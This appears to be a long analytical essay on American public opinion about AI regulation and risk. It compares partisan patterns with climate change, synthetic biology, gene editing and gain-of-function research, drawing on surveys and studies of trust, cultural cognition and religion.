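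In Pew Research Center's 2025 figures, the party gap reversed for the European Union, which Republicans trusted much less than the United States. If Republicans only distrusted rules, they might be expected to distrust American and European regulators alike. Perhaps they were loyal to their own country and president. Or they may have trusted the United States because they expected it to regulate lightly, whereas the EU is known for strict rules. The word "effectively" is consistent with either explanation. The parties were closer on China, which 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted as a regulator of AI.

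Americans who are suspicious of the federal government mostly don't want to leave AI to the states, though they often prefer state control on other issues. When Annenberg asked in the spring which level of government should take the lead on AI, 15% of each party chose the states. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to choose the federal government (47% against 57%), but the rest were unsure.

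Distrust of government can also lead people to support limits on technology. A Republican in Brunswick, Georgia, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that police surveillance cameras were government overreach and should be removed from his county. Someone could object to the state's use of AI for the same reason, and "regulatory scepticism" would be a misleading name for that view.

AI is less tied to presidential loyalties than other issues are. In an Annenberg survey, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap is large, but it was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey, and 22% of each party thought she would have done about the same as Trump.

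### Competition with China is a separate motive

A Republican might also oppose limits on AI because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. This differs from distrust of regulation because he expects the limits to slow American companies down, which someone who thinks rules never work has no reason to fear. The more dangerous he thinks AI is, the less he may want a rival government to have the best systems.

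In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). It was not too important or not at all important to 29% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans. Democrats were also more likely to think China was more advanced (43%, compared with 30% of Republicans), so complacency about who is winning does not explain the difference.

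This 20-point gap is close in size to the gap on regulation, but differences by age give a reason to doubt that one explains the other. The generations differ over American leadership even more than the parties do, with 56% of people aged 65 or older calling it highly important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Yet in Annenberg's summer survey, 70% of the older group and 74% of the younger one said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the spring, the older group was slightly more likely to say so. Older Americans therefore seem to want both American leadership on AI and more rules. Wanting to lead may still reduce Republicans' support for rules, but the effect isn't reliable enough to show up between generations.

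Support for limits on AI may depend heavily on whether they would also bind China. Someone who opposes limits only because China would ignore them should be willing to accept a treaty that China had signed, and the Program for Public Consultation found that 78% of Republicans favoured an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI. The answers of Trump's voters in the Politico poll suggested less support for a domestic pause.

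Few people in either party expect AI to help the United States against China. In Annenberg's spring survey, 47% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans said AI would have a negative impact on US competition with China, and about 5% of each expected a positive one. A "negative impact on competition" could mean that the United States falls behind or that the rivalry becomes more hostile. The answers do at least suggest that many Republicans who want to win the AI race are uneasy about it.

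### What predicts support for rules?

Party percentages cannot separate worry, trust and ideology, because the same people differ on all three. Researchers try to separate them with regression models.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults from the summer of 2023. The survey measured support for slowing AI down, through public campaigns or regulation, and for the stronger step of banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres needed to train it, and sentient machines. Perceived risk was the average of answers to four statements, one of which was that AI is likely to cause human extinction.

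Perceived risk was by far the best predictor. Among people with the same background and levels of trust, those one standard deviation higher in perceived risk scored, on average, 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for slowing down and 0.59 higher in support for bans. Political orientation predicted little. In the model without trust and perceived risk, conservatives were slightly more in favour of bans than liberals and no different on slowing down. Distrust of regulation would lead one to expect the reverse, but the result fits the polls of the time, in which Republicans were the warier party.

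Taken alone, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI down (−0.05). But people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and people with more of these other kinds of trust tend to support a slowdown less. When Bullock and colleagues compared people with equal trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted the government one standard deviation more scored 0.23 higher in support for slowing down. This looks like the first of the two reactions to a warning, in which people who doubt the regulator are less keen on regulation.

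The same data count against the second reaction, solution aversion, in which distrust of government makes people dismiss AI risk. People who trusted governments less were somewhat more worried. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.31 with a simple question about trust in governments and −0.12 with a broader measure that included governments' power to enforce rules on AI. Perhaps some people are wary of governments, companies and machines alike, and this general wariness hides a weaker effect in the other direction. The test is also indirect, because trusting the government is not the same as believing in regulation, but it is the closest thing to a test of solution aversion about AI in any of these surveys.

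In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey that measured how far 14,239 people in seven countries agreed that AI requires regulation. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more, as did those who knew more about AI. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government made a detectable difference.

This counts against the idea that people on the right are bound to oppose rules on AI. It is weaker evidence about American parties, because only 2,012 of the respondents were American and the model pools them with people in countries such as China, India and Brazil, where left and right mean different things. Also, almost anyone can agree that AI "requires regulation" without having much regulation in mind.

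Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment to deal with the vagueness. They showed people pairs of imaginary proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Safety mattered most. Proposals that put it first were chosen 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Ideology made no difference to these choices either. As in Campbell and Kay's design, chance decides which remedy a person sees, but this experiment does not test solution aversion because it measures what people think of the remedy, not how the remedy changes their view of the danger.

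Perceived risk and support for rules are strongly correlated in both surveys, but the reason is unclear. Fear of AI may make people want rules. People who dislike rules may also play down their fear, as solution aversion implies. Or something else, such as resentment of technology companies, may produce both fear and support for rules. Holding other attitudes constant in a regression model doesn't show which explanation is right. Bullock and colleagues treat perceived risk as a cause of policy views. If it is partly a result of those views, the figures of 0.49 and 0.59 overstate how much people's fears affect what they want from government.

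Interviewing the same people twice would help test whether distrust of regulation makes them dismiss AI risk. Annenberg did this with 1,241 people in 2026, and its spring sample included roughly 190 Republicans who thought the amount of regulation was about right. If solution aversion were at work, this group should have become less worried by the summer than Republicans who started out equally worried but wanted more regulation. Annenberg did not publish this comparison, but it did report that the share of the whole sample expecting a negative impact hardly changed.

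## Do people who doubt climate science also dismiss AI risk?

The simple prediction also assumed that doubt about climate science might carry over to warnings about AI. This is plausible, but hardly anyone has checked whether people who doubt climate science also dismiss AI risk, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Few risks divide Americans as sharply as climate change, so it is a useful comparison for the party gaps on AI. In Pew's survey of 3,524 adults in March 2026, the parties were 54 points apart on whether the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) quotes Pew as saying that this gap had been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016. The parties were just as divided over the remedy in the same survey, with 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supporting more federal action. Insurance Journal's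 *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that this gap had not fallen below 51 points in a decade.

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports a similar party split over the danger itself. Among Democrats, 68% expected global warming to threaten them or their way of life in their lifetime, compared with 12% of Republicans. Seven in ten Republicans thought the news exaggerated the problem, compared with 3% of Democrats.

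The 2026 partisan gaps on AI regulation and on the seriousness of AI risks are 22 to 24 points, less than half as large as the gap on climate. They are closer to the climate gap in 2001, when 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans told Gallup that human pollution was the main cause of warming. By 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%. Opinion on AI may never go the same way, but a gap of about 20 points, with majorities of both parties on the same side, can grow much larger, as it did on climate.

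Climate doubters are also a mixed group. In a Muhlenberg College survey (2025), 52% of Republicans said there was solid evidence that temperatures were rising, so many who doubt the human cause accept the warming. Younger Republicans are more likely than older ones to accept the human cause, though Pew Research Center found them far less likely to do so than Democrats of any age.

### Knowing more science doesn't close the gap

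In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested whether ignorance of science explains doubt about climate change, using a sample of 1,540 American adults. Participants rated the risk climate change posed to human health, safety or prosperity from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk), answered questions about basic science, and solved mathematical word problems.

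The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, found that people who were less concerned about climate change scored slightly higher on the test than people who were more concerned, averaging 12.6 correct answers out of 22 compared with 12.3. If ignorance caused the lack of concern, the less concerned group should have scored lower.

Kahan and colleagues preferred a different explanation, cultural cognition, which is the theory that people judge risks in ways that fit the values of the groups they belong to. They measured values on two scales:

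- **Hierarchy to egalitarianism.** People at the hierarchical end think authority should follow social rank, including rank based on things like gender, race and class. One item asked whether society needs to reduce inequalities between rich and poor, between races and between the sexes, and agreeing with it counted towards egalitarianism.
- **Individualism to communitarianism.** People at the individualist end think everyone should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society. One item asked whether government should limit people's choices for the good of society, and agreeing with it counted towards communitarianism.

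People in the top half of both scales are "hierarchical individualists" and people in the bottom half of both are "egalitarian communitarians". According to the theory, hierarchical individualists value commerce and industry, and sense that accepting an environmental danger would justify restricting these activities. This is close to solution aversion. Egalitarian communitarians already blame commerce and industry for inequality, so they readily believe that these are dangerous too.

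On a scale from 0 to 10, hierarchical individualists rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it at 7.4. The average hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. Yet the gap between the two groups was larger than the gap that party and ideology alone would predict between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats.

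In the study's best-known finding, the groups were further apart among people who knew more science. Egalitarian communitarians with higher test scores were more worried about climate change (a correlation of 0.08), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were less worried (−0.12). Both correlations are weak, each accounting for less than 2% of the variation in worry within its group. But if a lack of knowledge caused the disagreement, the groups should have been closer together among people who knew more. Kahan and colleagues found that the gap over nuclear power also widened with knowledge.

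Kahan and colleagues explain this pattern by how a belief affects a person's relationships. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but it can affect how his friends and colleagues treat him. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming might find that his coworkers avoid him. On their account, people who reason well are better at finding evidence for what their group believes and at explaining away the rest. They call this their best provisional interpretation and ask for experiments to test it. A survey can't show motives, and conservatives who know more science may also have read more criticism of climate research, which could also explain the pattern.

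### Does cultural cognition apply to AI?

Accepting that AI is dangerous could also justify restricting a large industry. So if AI took on the same cultural meaning as climate change, we would expect hierarchical individualists to play down the danger and egalitarian communitarians to play it up. A Republican engineer would then have a social reason to call the warnings hysterical, and her knowledge of computing would help her make that case.

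But the theory doesn't imply that every danger acquires such a meaning. The Cultural Cognition Project defends what it calls the "particularity thesis", which holds that people fight over climate change and a few other issues because their positions on them have become badges of group loyalty, not because they distrust science in general. Genetically modified food is a new technology that has not become one of these issues. The project has repeatedly found no meaningful division over it among the public, by party or by values, although many commentators claim that liberals fear it much as conservatives doubt climate change.

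Republicans' other environmental worries fit the particularity thesis too. The news agency UPI (2026) reported that, of the environmental problems in Gallup's March survey, climate change worried Republicans least, with 6% worrying about it a great deal. Pollution of drinking water worried them most, at 38%. If Republicans simply disbelieved anyone who warned of environmental harm, their level of worry would not vary so much from one problem to the next.

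If the particularity thesis is right, a person's doubts about climate science reveal little about what they think of AI, and the theory of cultural cognition cannot predict much about AI in advance. The theory can predict which side is likely to worry more once views on a danger become a sign of group loyalty, but not whether AI will divide the parties.

### Do conservatives distrust only scientists who study harm?

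Another explanation for the climate gap is that people trust some kinds of scientists more than others. McCright, Dentzman and colleagues (2013), in *The influence of political ideology on trust in science*, argued that "conservatives distrust science" is too simple. They distinguished production scientists, whose work leads to new technologies and products, from impact scientists, who study how these affect health and the environment. Conservatives trusted impact scientists less than other people did, but production scientists slightly more.

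Dunlap, who developed the underlying theory with McCright, thinks conservatives reject evidence of environmental damage because they want to protect the present economic system. Oreskes and Conway (2022) similarly argue that conservatives came to deny climate change because they saw market regulation as a step towards socialism.

It is unclear what this distinction implies for AI, because some of the people who warn about AI also build it, whereas a toxicologist who warns about a pesticide usually did not invent it. A conservative who hears an AI engineer describe the danger is hearing a production scientist do an impact scientist's job. He might trust her because she makes products and seems to be speaking against her own interests, or distrust her because she sounds like an environmentalist. Asking people about both kinds of AI researcher would help settle this.

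The evidence for the distinction is also shaky. Dunlap praised the research but called it preliminary, described the effects of ideology as modest and wanted replications with more representative samples. A much larger study has since cast doubt on the half of the result that concerns production scientists. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam asked 7,800 American adults about 35 scientific fields and found that conservatives were more sceptical even of fields that contribute to economic growth, according to CIDRAP's *US political conservatives have deep, unbudging suspicion of science, survey suggests*. Perhaps the earlier finding was a fluke, or conservatives have changed their minds since 2013.

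In an October 2025 Pew survey, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, according to The Spokesman-Review. The gap is far wider than before the COVID-19 pandemic because Republicans lost confidence, while Democrats' confidence hardly changed.

This general distrust is too rare to explain most doubt about climate science. If 65% of Republicans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, and only 21% accept that humans are causing most of the warming, then at least 44% trust scientists but don't accept the human cause. That is more than half of the Republicans who don't accept it. The two figures come from different Pew surveys five months apart, and "a fair amount" of confidence is modest, but the gap between the figures is large. Many Republicans apparently reject what climate scientists say about the cause of warming without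 distrusting scientists in general, so they could still listen to scientists who warn about AI.

### The missing correlation

We have found no survey that reports the correlation between doubting climate science and dismissing AI risk, with or without an adjustment for party. Researchers could test for it directly by asking the same people about both, then comparing people within the same party in case party explains the whole pattern.

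Party averages can't show whether the people who doubt climate science are the same people who aren't worried about AI. More Republicans than Democrats doubt climate science, and in 2026 fewer Republicans worried about AI, but those who doubt and those who aren't worried could be different people within each party. In a hypothetical group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, 20 Democrats and 80 Republicans doubt climate science, while 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans worry about AI. The table gives three ways these totals could arise.

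| Number worried about AI | Doubters worry less | Doubt makes no difference | Doubters worry more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Democrats who doubt climate science | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 80 Democrats who accept it | 56 | 48 | 44 |
| 80 Republicans who doubt it | 24 | 32 | 36 |
| 20 Republicans who accept it | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| All 100 doubters | 28 | 44 | 52 |
| All 100 accepters | 72 | 56 | 48 |

Party percentages alone can't distinguish these cases, because 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans are worried about AI in all of them. Climate doubters are far less worried than other people in one case and slightly more worried in another. Even when doubt makes no difference within either party, only 44% of doubters are worried, compared with 56% of other people, because most doubters are Republicans. Anyone who ignored party would wrongly conclude from that gap that doubting climate science makes people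 complacent about AI.

Several pollsters have data that could answer this question better. AP-NORC surveyed 3,154 adults about both climate change and AI in September 2025, but its report, *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), presents the results on the two subjects separately. Gallup also asked the same people about both in March 2026, though its AI questions were about data centres.

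Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey comes closer to the right question because it covered harm from AI alongside other global risks. However, each person rated only five risks drawn at random from 15, according to the questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B*. Around 190 of the 2,000 respondents would therefore have rated both AI and the failure to address climate change. A correlation from so few people would have a margin of error of about ±0.14, so the sample would be enough to show a strong link but not a weak one.

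Other researchers have studied how people's fears correlate, but only for fears about AI. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch et al., 2024) surveyed 400 registered voters about 18 dangers. Voters who thought AI was likely to cause a civilisational catastrophe also tended to expect it to cause a financial meltdown, whereas AI experts treated the two as more separate. The public's fears about different AI risks therefore seem to be related, but the study doesn't show whether they are also related to fears about climate change.

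### When climate change comes first

Some people dismiss warnings about AI because they worry about the climate, which is the opposite of the simple prediction that people who doubt climate science also dismiss AI risk. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

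*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Moss and Sleegers, 2023) surveyed another 1,101 Americans and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. The most common theme, in 36% of these comments, was that other priorities mattered more. Other themes were that AI would not cause extinction (23%) and that it was not a threat yet (22%). The sample was not representative of the country, and half of those who disagreed were 30 or younger, so these percentages may not hold for the 26% in the earlier survey.

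Many of the people with other priorities compared AI with the dangers named in the statement. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." People also often brought up climate change, which the statement did not mention. One called it "a closer problem" than AI, and another wanted to divert resources from AI to climate change and social movements. Moss and Sleegers do not report how many people mentioned climate change.

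Among people who disagreed, 43% of younger people put other priorities first, compared with 28% of older people. Moss and Sleegers thought this made sense because many of the comments were about climate change or other progressive causes, but they had not predicted it and wanted a larger study to confirm it. They found few other differences between groups and report none by party. Their results are also about priorities, and a person can rank AI below climate change and still fear it. Moss and Sleegers also note that people's explanations may be rationalisations.

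A poll by Rethink Priorities (April 2023) asked 2,444 adults to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction and reported the results by party. Nuclear war came first, at 42%, and climate change second. Only 4% chose AI (3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans). Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change, and some Republicans seem to have chosen AI instead.

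Democrats may worry less about AI because they worry about the climate, but this result could also arise because the question allowed only one answer. A Democrat who thought climate change had a 10% chance of ending humanity and AI a 9% chance would choose climate change, and the poll would not record her fear of AI.

Readers of Moss and Sleegers disagreed about whether the statement should have mentioned climate change. One thought that leaving it out made the statement seem right-wing. Another guessed that including it would put off people on the right, who dislike the subject, and people on the left, who would think the comparison belittled climate change. Moss replied that nobody knew the size or even the direction of the effect, although an experiment would be cheap.

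Worry about AI has since become more common in many countries. In GlobeScan's *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023), 64% of people across 31 countries and territories called climate change a very serious global challenge, while 26% said the same about AI. In a 2026 survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). The two surveys' questions are too different to measure the change. Gallup found that 44% of Americans worried a great deal about climate change in March 2026, close to the record of 46% in 2020. This suggests that Americans' capacity for worry is not so limited that rising concern about AI reduces concern about the climate.

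### When AI is itself an environmental worry

AI also uses a lot of energy and water, so people can worry about AI because they worry about the climate. In the AP-NORC survey, 41% of adults were extremely or very concerned about AI's impact on the environment. Fewer were this concerned about the impact of meat production (29%), cryptocurrency (29%) or air travel (23%).

McDermott and Sanders, who reported on the survey for the Associated Press, explain that data centres need huge amounts of electricity, which in many places will come from power plants that burn coal, oil or gas. A young Democrat in New York told them that AI used an "absurd amount" of energy and that its contribution to climate change seemed "very awful" to him.

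The partisan gap on AI's environmental impact varies between surveys. EPIC reported gaps of only 9 and 13 points on AI and the environment, using the same data. Gallup (2026) found a much wider gap six months later, when 56% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans said they worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres. Gallup lists independents separately, so its party groups may contain fewer people who only lean towards a party, and its figures count only those who worry "a great deal".

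This kind of worry makes broad questions about AI harder to interpret. A Democrat thinking of emissions may tell a pollster that the risks of AI are very serious without having an opinion on whether humans could lose control of it. Part of the party gap on AI in 2026 may therefore be the old climate gap, which became relevant to AI as companies built more data centres. Annenberg's summer survey gives this some support, since the party gap was wider on the environment (21 points) than on jobs or children's safety. A survey testing the link between climate doubt and views on AI risk would need to ask about misuse and loss of control separately from energy and water.

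Doubt about climate change doesn't stop Republicans from worrying about data centres. In the Gallup survey, 27% of Republicans worried a great deal about the centres' environmental impact, but only 6% worried a great deal about climate change. Even if all of the 6% were among the 27%, more than three-quarters of the Republicans who worried a great deal about data centres did not worry as much about climate change. The survey included only 1,000 adults, so both percentages are rough, but the difference between them is large.

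The cost of electricity is one likely reason. Climate Power (2026), which campaigns for climate action, asked people to choose between pairs of concerns about data centres. When rising utility bills were one of the two options, conservatives chose them 67% of the time and liberals 62%.

Many Republicans also object to having a data centre nearby. Gallup found that 63% of Republicans opposed building one in their area, compared with 75% of Democrats. Annenberg's figure for Republicans that spring was only 39%. The lack of a middle option in Gallup's question may partly explain the difference. But Gallup asked about nuclear power plants in the same way, and only 43% of Republicans opposed having one in their area.

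## Who worries about synthetic biology?

Conservatives tend to worry less than other people about environmental dangers such as climate change and nuclear power, but when researchers first asked Americans about synthetic biology, conservatives worried more.

*Cultural Cognition and Synthetic Biology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Mandel and Kahan, 2008) surveyed 1,500 Americans from an online panel. It compared people's concern about synthetic biology with their politics, religion and cultural values, such as whether they thought authority should follow social rank. Hierarchical, conservative and highly religious people were the most concerned, although these groups are normally the most sceptical about environmental risks. The sample as a whole was not especially alarmed, with 54% agreeing that the benefits of synthetic biology would outweigh its risks and 43% disagreeing.

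Braman and colleagues first suggested that people express a commitment to traditional forms of authority through what they choose to fear. On this view, a conservative who dismisses global warming is defending industry, and one who objects to man-made organisms is defending the church. A year later, the researchers put more weight on religion alone and attributed the reversal to synthetic biology's seemingly anti-religious connotations.

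The two explanations lead to different predictions. If religion explains the worry, devout people on the left should be worried too, and secular conservatives should not be. If authority in general explains it, secular conservatives should also be uneasy. The survey was not an experiment, so it could not settle which explanation is right. A better test would describe the same engineered bacterium to everyone, but tell only half of them that scientists had "created life".

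The study's biggest weakness is that hardly anyone knew what synthetic biology was. About 82% of the sample said they knew nothing or little about it, and only 2% said they knew a lot. In a telephone survey of 1,003 adults that August, Peter D. Hart Research Associates (2008) found that 67% had never heard of it. Kahan's group, the Cultural Cognition Project, has since argued that surveys about genetically modified food are similarly invalid, because Americans eat the food without having any opinion of it, and asking whether they fear it creates an attitude instead of measuring one.

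That criticism applies at least as well to synthetic biology, but it doesn't make the result meaningless. If people had answered at random, their answers would not have varied with their religion or politics, so they must have been reacting to something, perhaps the word "synthetic". When Hart asked people in 2013 what "synthetic biology" brought to mind, the most common response, given by 31%, was that it was unnatural, man-made or artificial. The study may therefore have measured how different people react to the idea of artificial life, which is a poor guide to how worried they would be about a particular danger once they understood it.

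### Religion predicts worry better than party

Later surveys support the part of the finding about religion. 2020 Science's *Synthetic biology and the public* (2008), a post on a science blog, looked at how people in Hart's first survey answered after hearing about the possible risks and benefits. Those who never attended religious services were evenly split over which were greater, while those who attended at least once a week leaned towards saying the risks were. The post points out that the same survey's answers on nanotechnology count against the explanation that churchgoers are just more cautious about everything.

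The most detailed figures are in Hart Research Associates' *Awareness & Impressions Of Synthetic Biology* (2013), a report on a telephone survey of 804 adults. Interviewers asked for people's first impressions, read them a description of the technology, and asked again. The share who thought the risks would outweigh the benefits rose from 15% to 33%. It rose from 20% to 42% among people who attended religious services weekly, and from 13% to 20% among people with no religion.

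The poll's description of synthetic biology may explain some of this. It mentioned cheaper medicines and cleaner fuels, but also escaped organisms, weapons, and "moral and ethical questions about how life is defined". Religious respondents who had never thought about the subject heard a moral objection to it just before giving an opinion. The poll is probably better evidence of how religious Americans would respond to a public argument about synthetic biology than of what they already thought.

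Hart Research Associates did not break down these answers by party, but it did break down answers about two uses of the technology: a fertiliser containing altered soil bacteria that make roots grow faster, and food additives, such as vanilla flavouring, made by bacteria. The table gives the share of each group who called each use a negative development that concerned them.

| Group | Fertiliser | Food additives |
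|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 52% | 67% |
| Republicans | 54% | 56% |
| Attend services weekly | 62% | 68% |
| Rarely or never attend | 42% | 61% |
| Evangelicals | 71% | 70% |
| No religion | 30% | 51% |

Democrats and Republicans differed by only 2 points in their worry about fertiliser, a negligible gap in a survey of this size, while evangelicals and people with no religion differed by 41 points. Democrats were more worried than Republicans about food additives, by 11 points. If conservatism itself made people fear engineered organisms, Republicans should have been more worried than Democrats about both.

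Religious people also belong to both parties, which helps explain why a strong religious divide can barely show up in the party figures. In the same poll, 47% of evangelicals wanted to ban research until scientists understood the risks better, but so did 48% of African Americans and 47% of Hispanics, two groups that mostly voted Democratic at the time. Education made about as much difference as religion, race or ethnicity. A ban was supported by 47% of people who had not gone beyond high school, compared with 24% of college graduates. Some of the apparent effect of religion may be due to education, and poll results reported one characteristic at a time cannot separate the two.

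*Mapping the landscape of public attitudes on synthetic biology* (Akin, Rose and colleagues, 2017) used nationally representative surveys to analyse several characteristics together. Support for the technology was linked to religiosity, trust in scientists and deference to scientific authority. Deference seemed to limit the influence of religiosity and trust, so a devout person who thinks scientists should have the final say on scientific matters may not be much more wary than anyone else.

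The claim that hierarchical people are among the most concerned has held up less well. The Cultural Cognition Project's *U.S. risk-perception/polarization snapshot*, an undated post about a separate national survey, compares how people with different cultural values perceive many risks. It describes synthetic biology as fairly low in importance to the public and "free of cultural polarization", unlike climate change and handguns. The post doesn't compare religious and secular people, so it is compatible with Hart's results. But it is hard to reconcile with the original finding about hierarchical people, which came from the same research group.

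### Moral objection and fear of catastrophe

People could tell a pollster that the risks of synthetic biology outweigh its benefits because they think creating artificial life is wrong, or because they think a terrorist will build a virus. These two groups would want different things done. Better laboratory security might reassure the second group but would not address the first group's objection.

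In 2013, Hart Research Associates asked people which of several concerns worried them most. Twenty-eight percent chose the creation of harmful things such as biological weapons, and 27% chose the view that creating artificial life is morally wrong. Another 20% chose harm to human health, and 12% chose damage to the environment. Among evangelicals, 53% chose the moral objection.

Among people who thought the risks outweighed the benefits, 42% chose the moral objection, compared with 12% of those who thought the benefits were greater. Worry about weapons was at least as common among the technology's supporters (32%) as among its critics (26%).

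With some arithmetic, these percentages show how poorly the general question measures fear of catastrophe. People who thought the risks were greater made up 33% of the sample, and 26% of them worried most about weapons, which is about 9% of all adults. But 28% of all adults worried most about weapons. So roughly two-thirds of the people whose main worry was weapons did not say that the risks outweighed the benefits. Of those whose main worry was moral, about half did say so. (Each person could pick only one concern, so some of the moral objectors may have been nearly as afraid of weapons.)

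The religious pattern in these surveys, including the original one, may be a poor guide to who fears an engineered pandemic. Most of the surveys measured how people weighed overall risks against benefits, and that judgment depended heavily on moral objections.

Synthetic biology seems to cause more moral unease than other new technologies. Akin and colleagues found that Americans had more moral reservations about it than about the other issues in their surveys. In slides about that research, Scheufele (2025) compares synthetic biology with nuclear power and nanotechnology on two statements, one about conflict with moral or religious views and one about blurring the line between God and man.

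In two focus groups in Baltimore in 2008, people with and without a religious background were uncomfortable with the idea of creating life. Pacific Standard's *Gauging the ‘Yuck Factor’ of Synthetic Biology* reports that David Rejeski, who ran the Wilson Center's work on synthetic biology, called this reaction the "yuck factor". One man in the focus groups had a more practical fear that a scientist who could not legally make a dangerous organism in the United States would make it somewhere with no such laws.

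Synthetic biologists have rather different values from the people they would need to reassure. *The values of synthetic biology*, by Rose, Howell and colleagues, surveyed 790 American researchers who had published in the field. Three-quarters were liberal on social issues, half said religion gave them no guidance in daily life, and 84% thought synthetic biology morally acceptable. But about a quarter either agreed that it could let people "play god" or would not say either way. If synthetic biology became a national controversy, a religious conservative could easily see these researchers as on the other side. So far, few people have paid enough attention for that to happen.

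### Gene editing and engineered mosquitoes

People know more about editing the human genome, and here too the main divisions are over religion and the purpose of the work. In 2017, *Science* published a survey of 1,600 adults taken that winter, according to The Verge's *Two-thirds of Americans approve of editing human DNA to treat disease*. *Survey*, from the bioethics news site BioEdge, reports that about two-thirds expressed some support for editing as a treatment, but only a third supported using it to enhance healthy people. It says religion and knowledge of the technology shaped people's views.

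Even people who like the technology may want to go slowly. In a May 2015 poll of 1,018 adults, the Wilson Center's *Public Mixed on New Technology to Edit DNA* found that 72% favoured or leaned towards a ban on gene editing in humans until there were ethical guidelines and safety controls. Supporters of the ban outnumbered opponents in every demographic group. As with AI, people wanted a strict rule despite general doubts about government rules.

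Gene drives are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, for example to wipe out mosquitoes that carry malaria. Pollsters have asked more often about simpler engineered insects that cannot reproduce or whose offspring die. In Hart Research Associates' 2013 survey, 51% would support releasing such mosquitoes if a disease broke out in their area, and 37% would oppose it. Men were more supportive than women, and white people more than African Americans or Hispanics. People might be warier of a gene drive because it would be harder to reverse. The mosquito question also doesn't show how the parties would divide.

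People's opinions of other engineered organisms also depend on their purpose. In an earlier poll for the Wilson Center, Americans favoured encouraging synthetic biofuels by 52% to 38%, even though hearing about the risks of synthetic biology had made them more concerned. A person's general attitude to the technology therefore only roughly predicts their opinion of any one product.

### The parties disagree more about regulation

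Party differences are clearest on who should oversee the research. In 2010, Democrats preferred federal regulation to voluntary guidelines by 64% to 28%, while Republicans were almost evenly split, 42% to 44%, according to Live Science's *One-Third of Americans Back Ban on Synthetic Biology*. By 2013, 60% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans wanted federal regulation. The party gap in support for regulation grew from 22 points to 28, but the change could be due to chance because the later survey included only a few hundred people from each party.

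These gaps are similar to those on AI regulation in 2026. Barack Obama was president during both surveys, so some Republicans may have been rejecting his administration rather than regulation itself. On the fertiliser question, by contrast, Republicans were as worried as Democrats.

### How gain-of-function research became a Republican concern

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the controversial kind could make a pathogen more dangerous. Scientists were arguing about it long before COVID-19. In 2011, two laboratories announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics said such work could cause a pandemic, while supporters said it could help the world prepare for one.

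The politics of gain-of-function research at the time did not follow the later pattern. In 2014, the Obama administration paused federal funding for some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health lifted the pause in 2017, when Donald Trump was president. Few voters would have known about either decision.

COVID-19 made the subject partisan. The pandemic began in Wuhan, a city with a major laboratory for studying bat coronaviruses, and the National Institutes of Health had funded some of that laboratory's work through an American organisation, EcoHealth Alliance. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, accused Anthony Fauci, a senior official at the institutes, of funding gain-of-function research there. Fauci denied it. They disagreed partly about what counts as gain-of-function research, and scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether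 the virus came from an animal or a laboratory.

For many Republicans, the lab-leak theory combined distrust of China, anger at Fauci over pandemic restrictions, and the suspicion that experts had dismissed a laboratory accident too quickly. Disliking public health officials now gave someone a reason to take one kind of biological danger more seriously. This is close to the reverse of solution aversion, in which that dislike would be a reason to deny the danger.

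By early 2023, however, about half of Democrats told YouGov that the virus had probably come from a laboratory in China, as did more than eight in ten Republicans. That year, Congress voted to declassify intelligence on the origin of the virus, and the bill passed the House of Representatives by 419 votes to none.

Opinion about the origin of COVID-19 is also an imperfect measure of worry about engineered pathogens. A person can be sure that the virus leaked from a laboratory and blame China for it without giving any thought to future experiments, and someone who thinks it came from a market might still be terrified of what a laboratory could produce.

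Over the same years, spending on pandemics became a Democratic cause. Democrats were more worried than Republicans about the virus itself and more willing to accept restrictions. Congress passed Joe Biden's main pandemic relief law in 2021 without any Republican votes. Later that year, his administration proposed spending about $65 billion on preparing for future pandemics, including faster vaccines and better monitoring, but Congress never provided most of the money.

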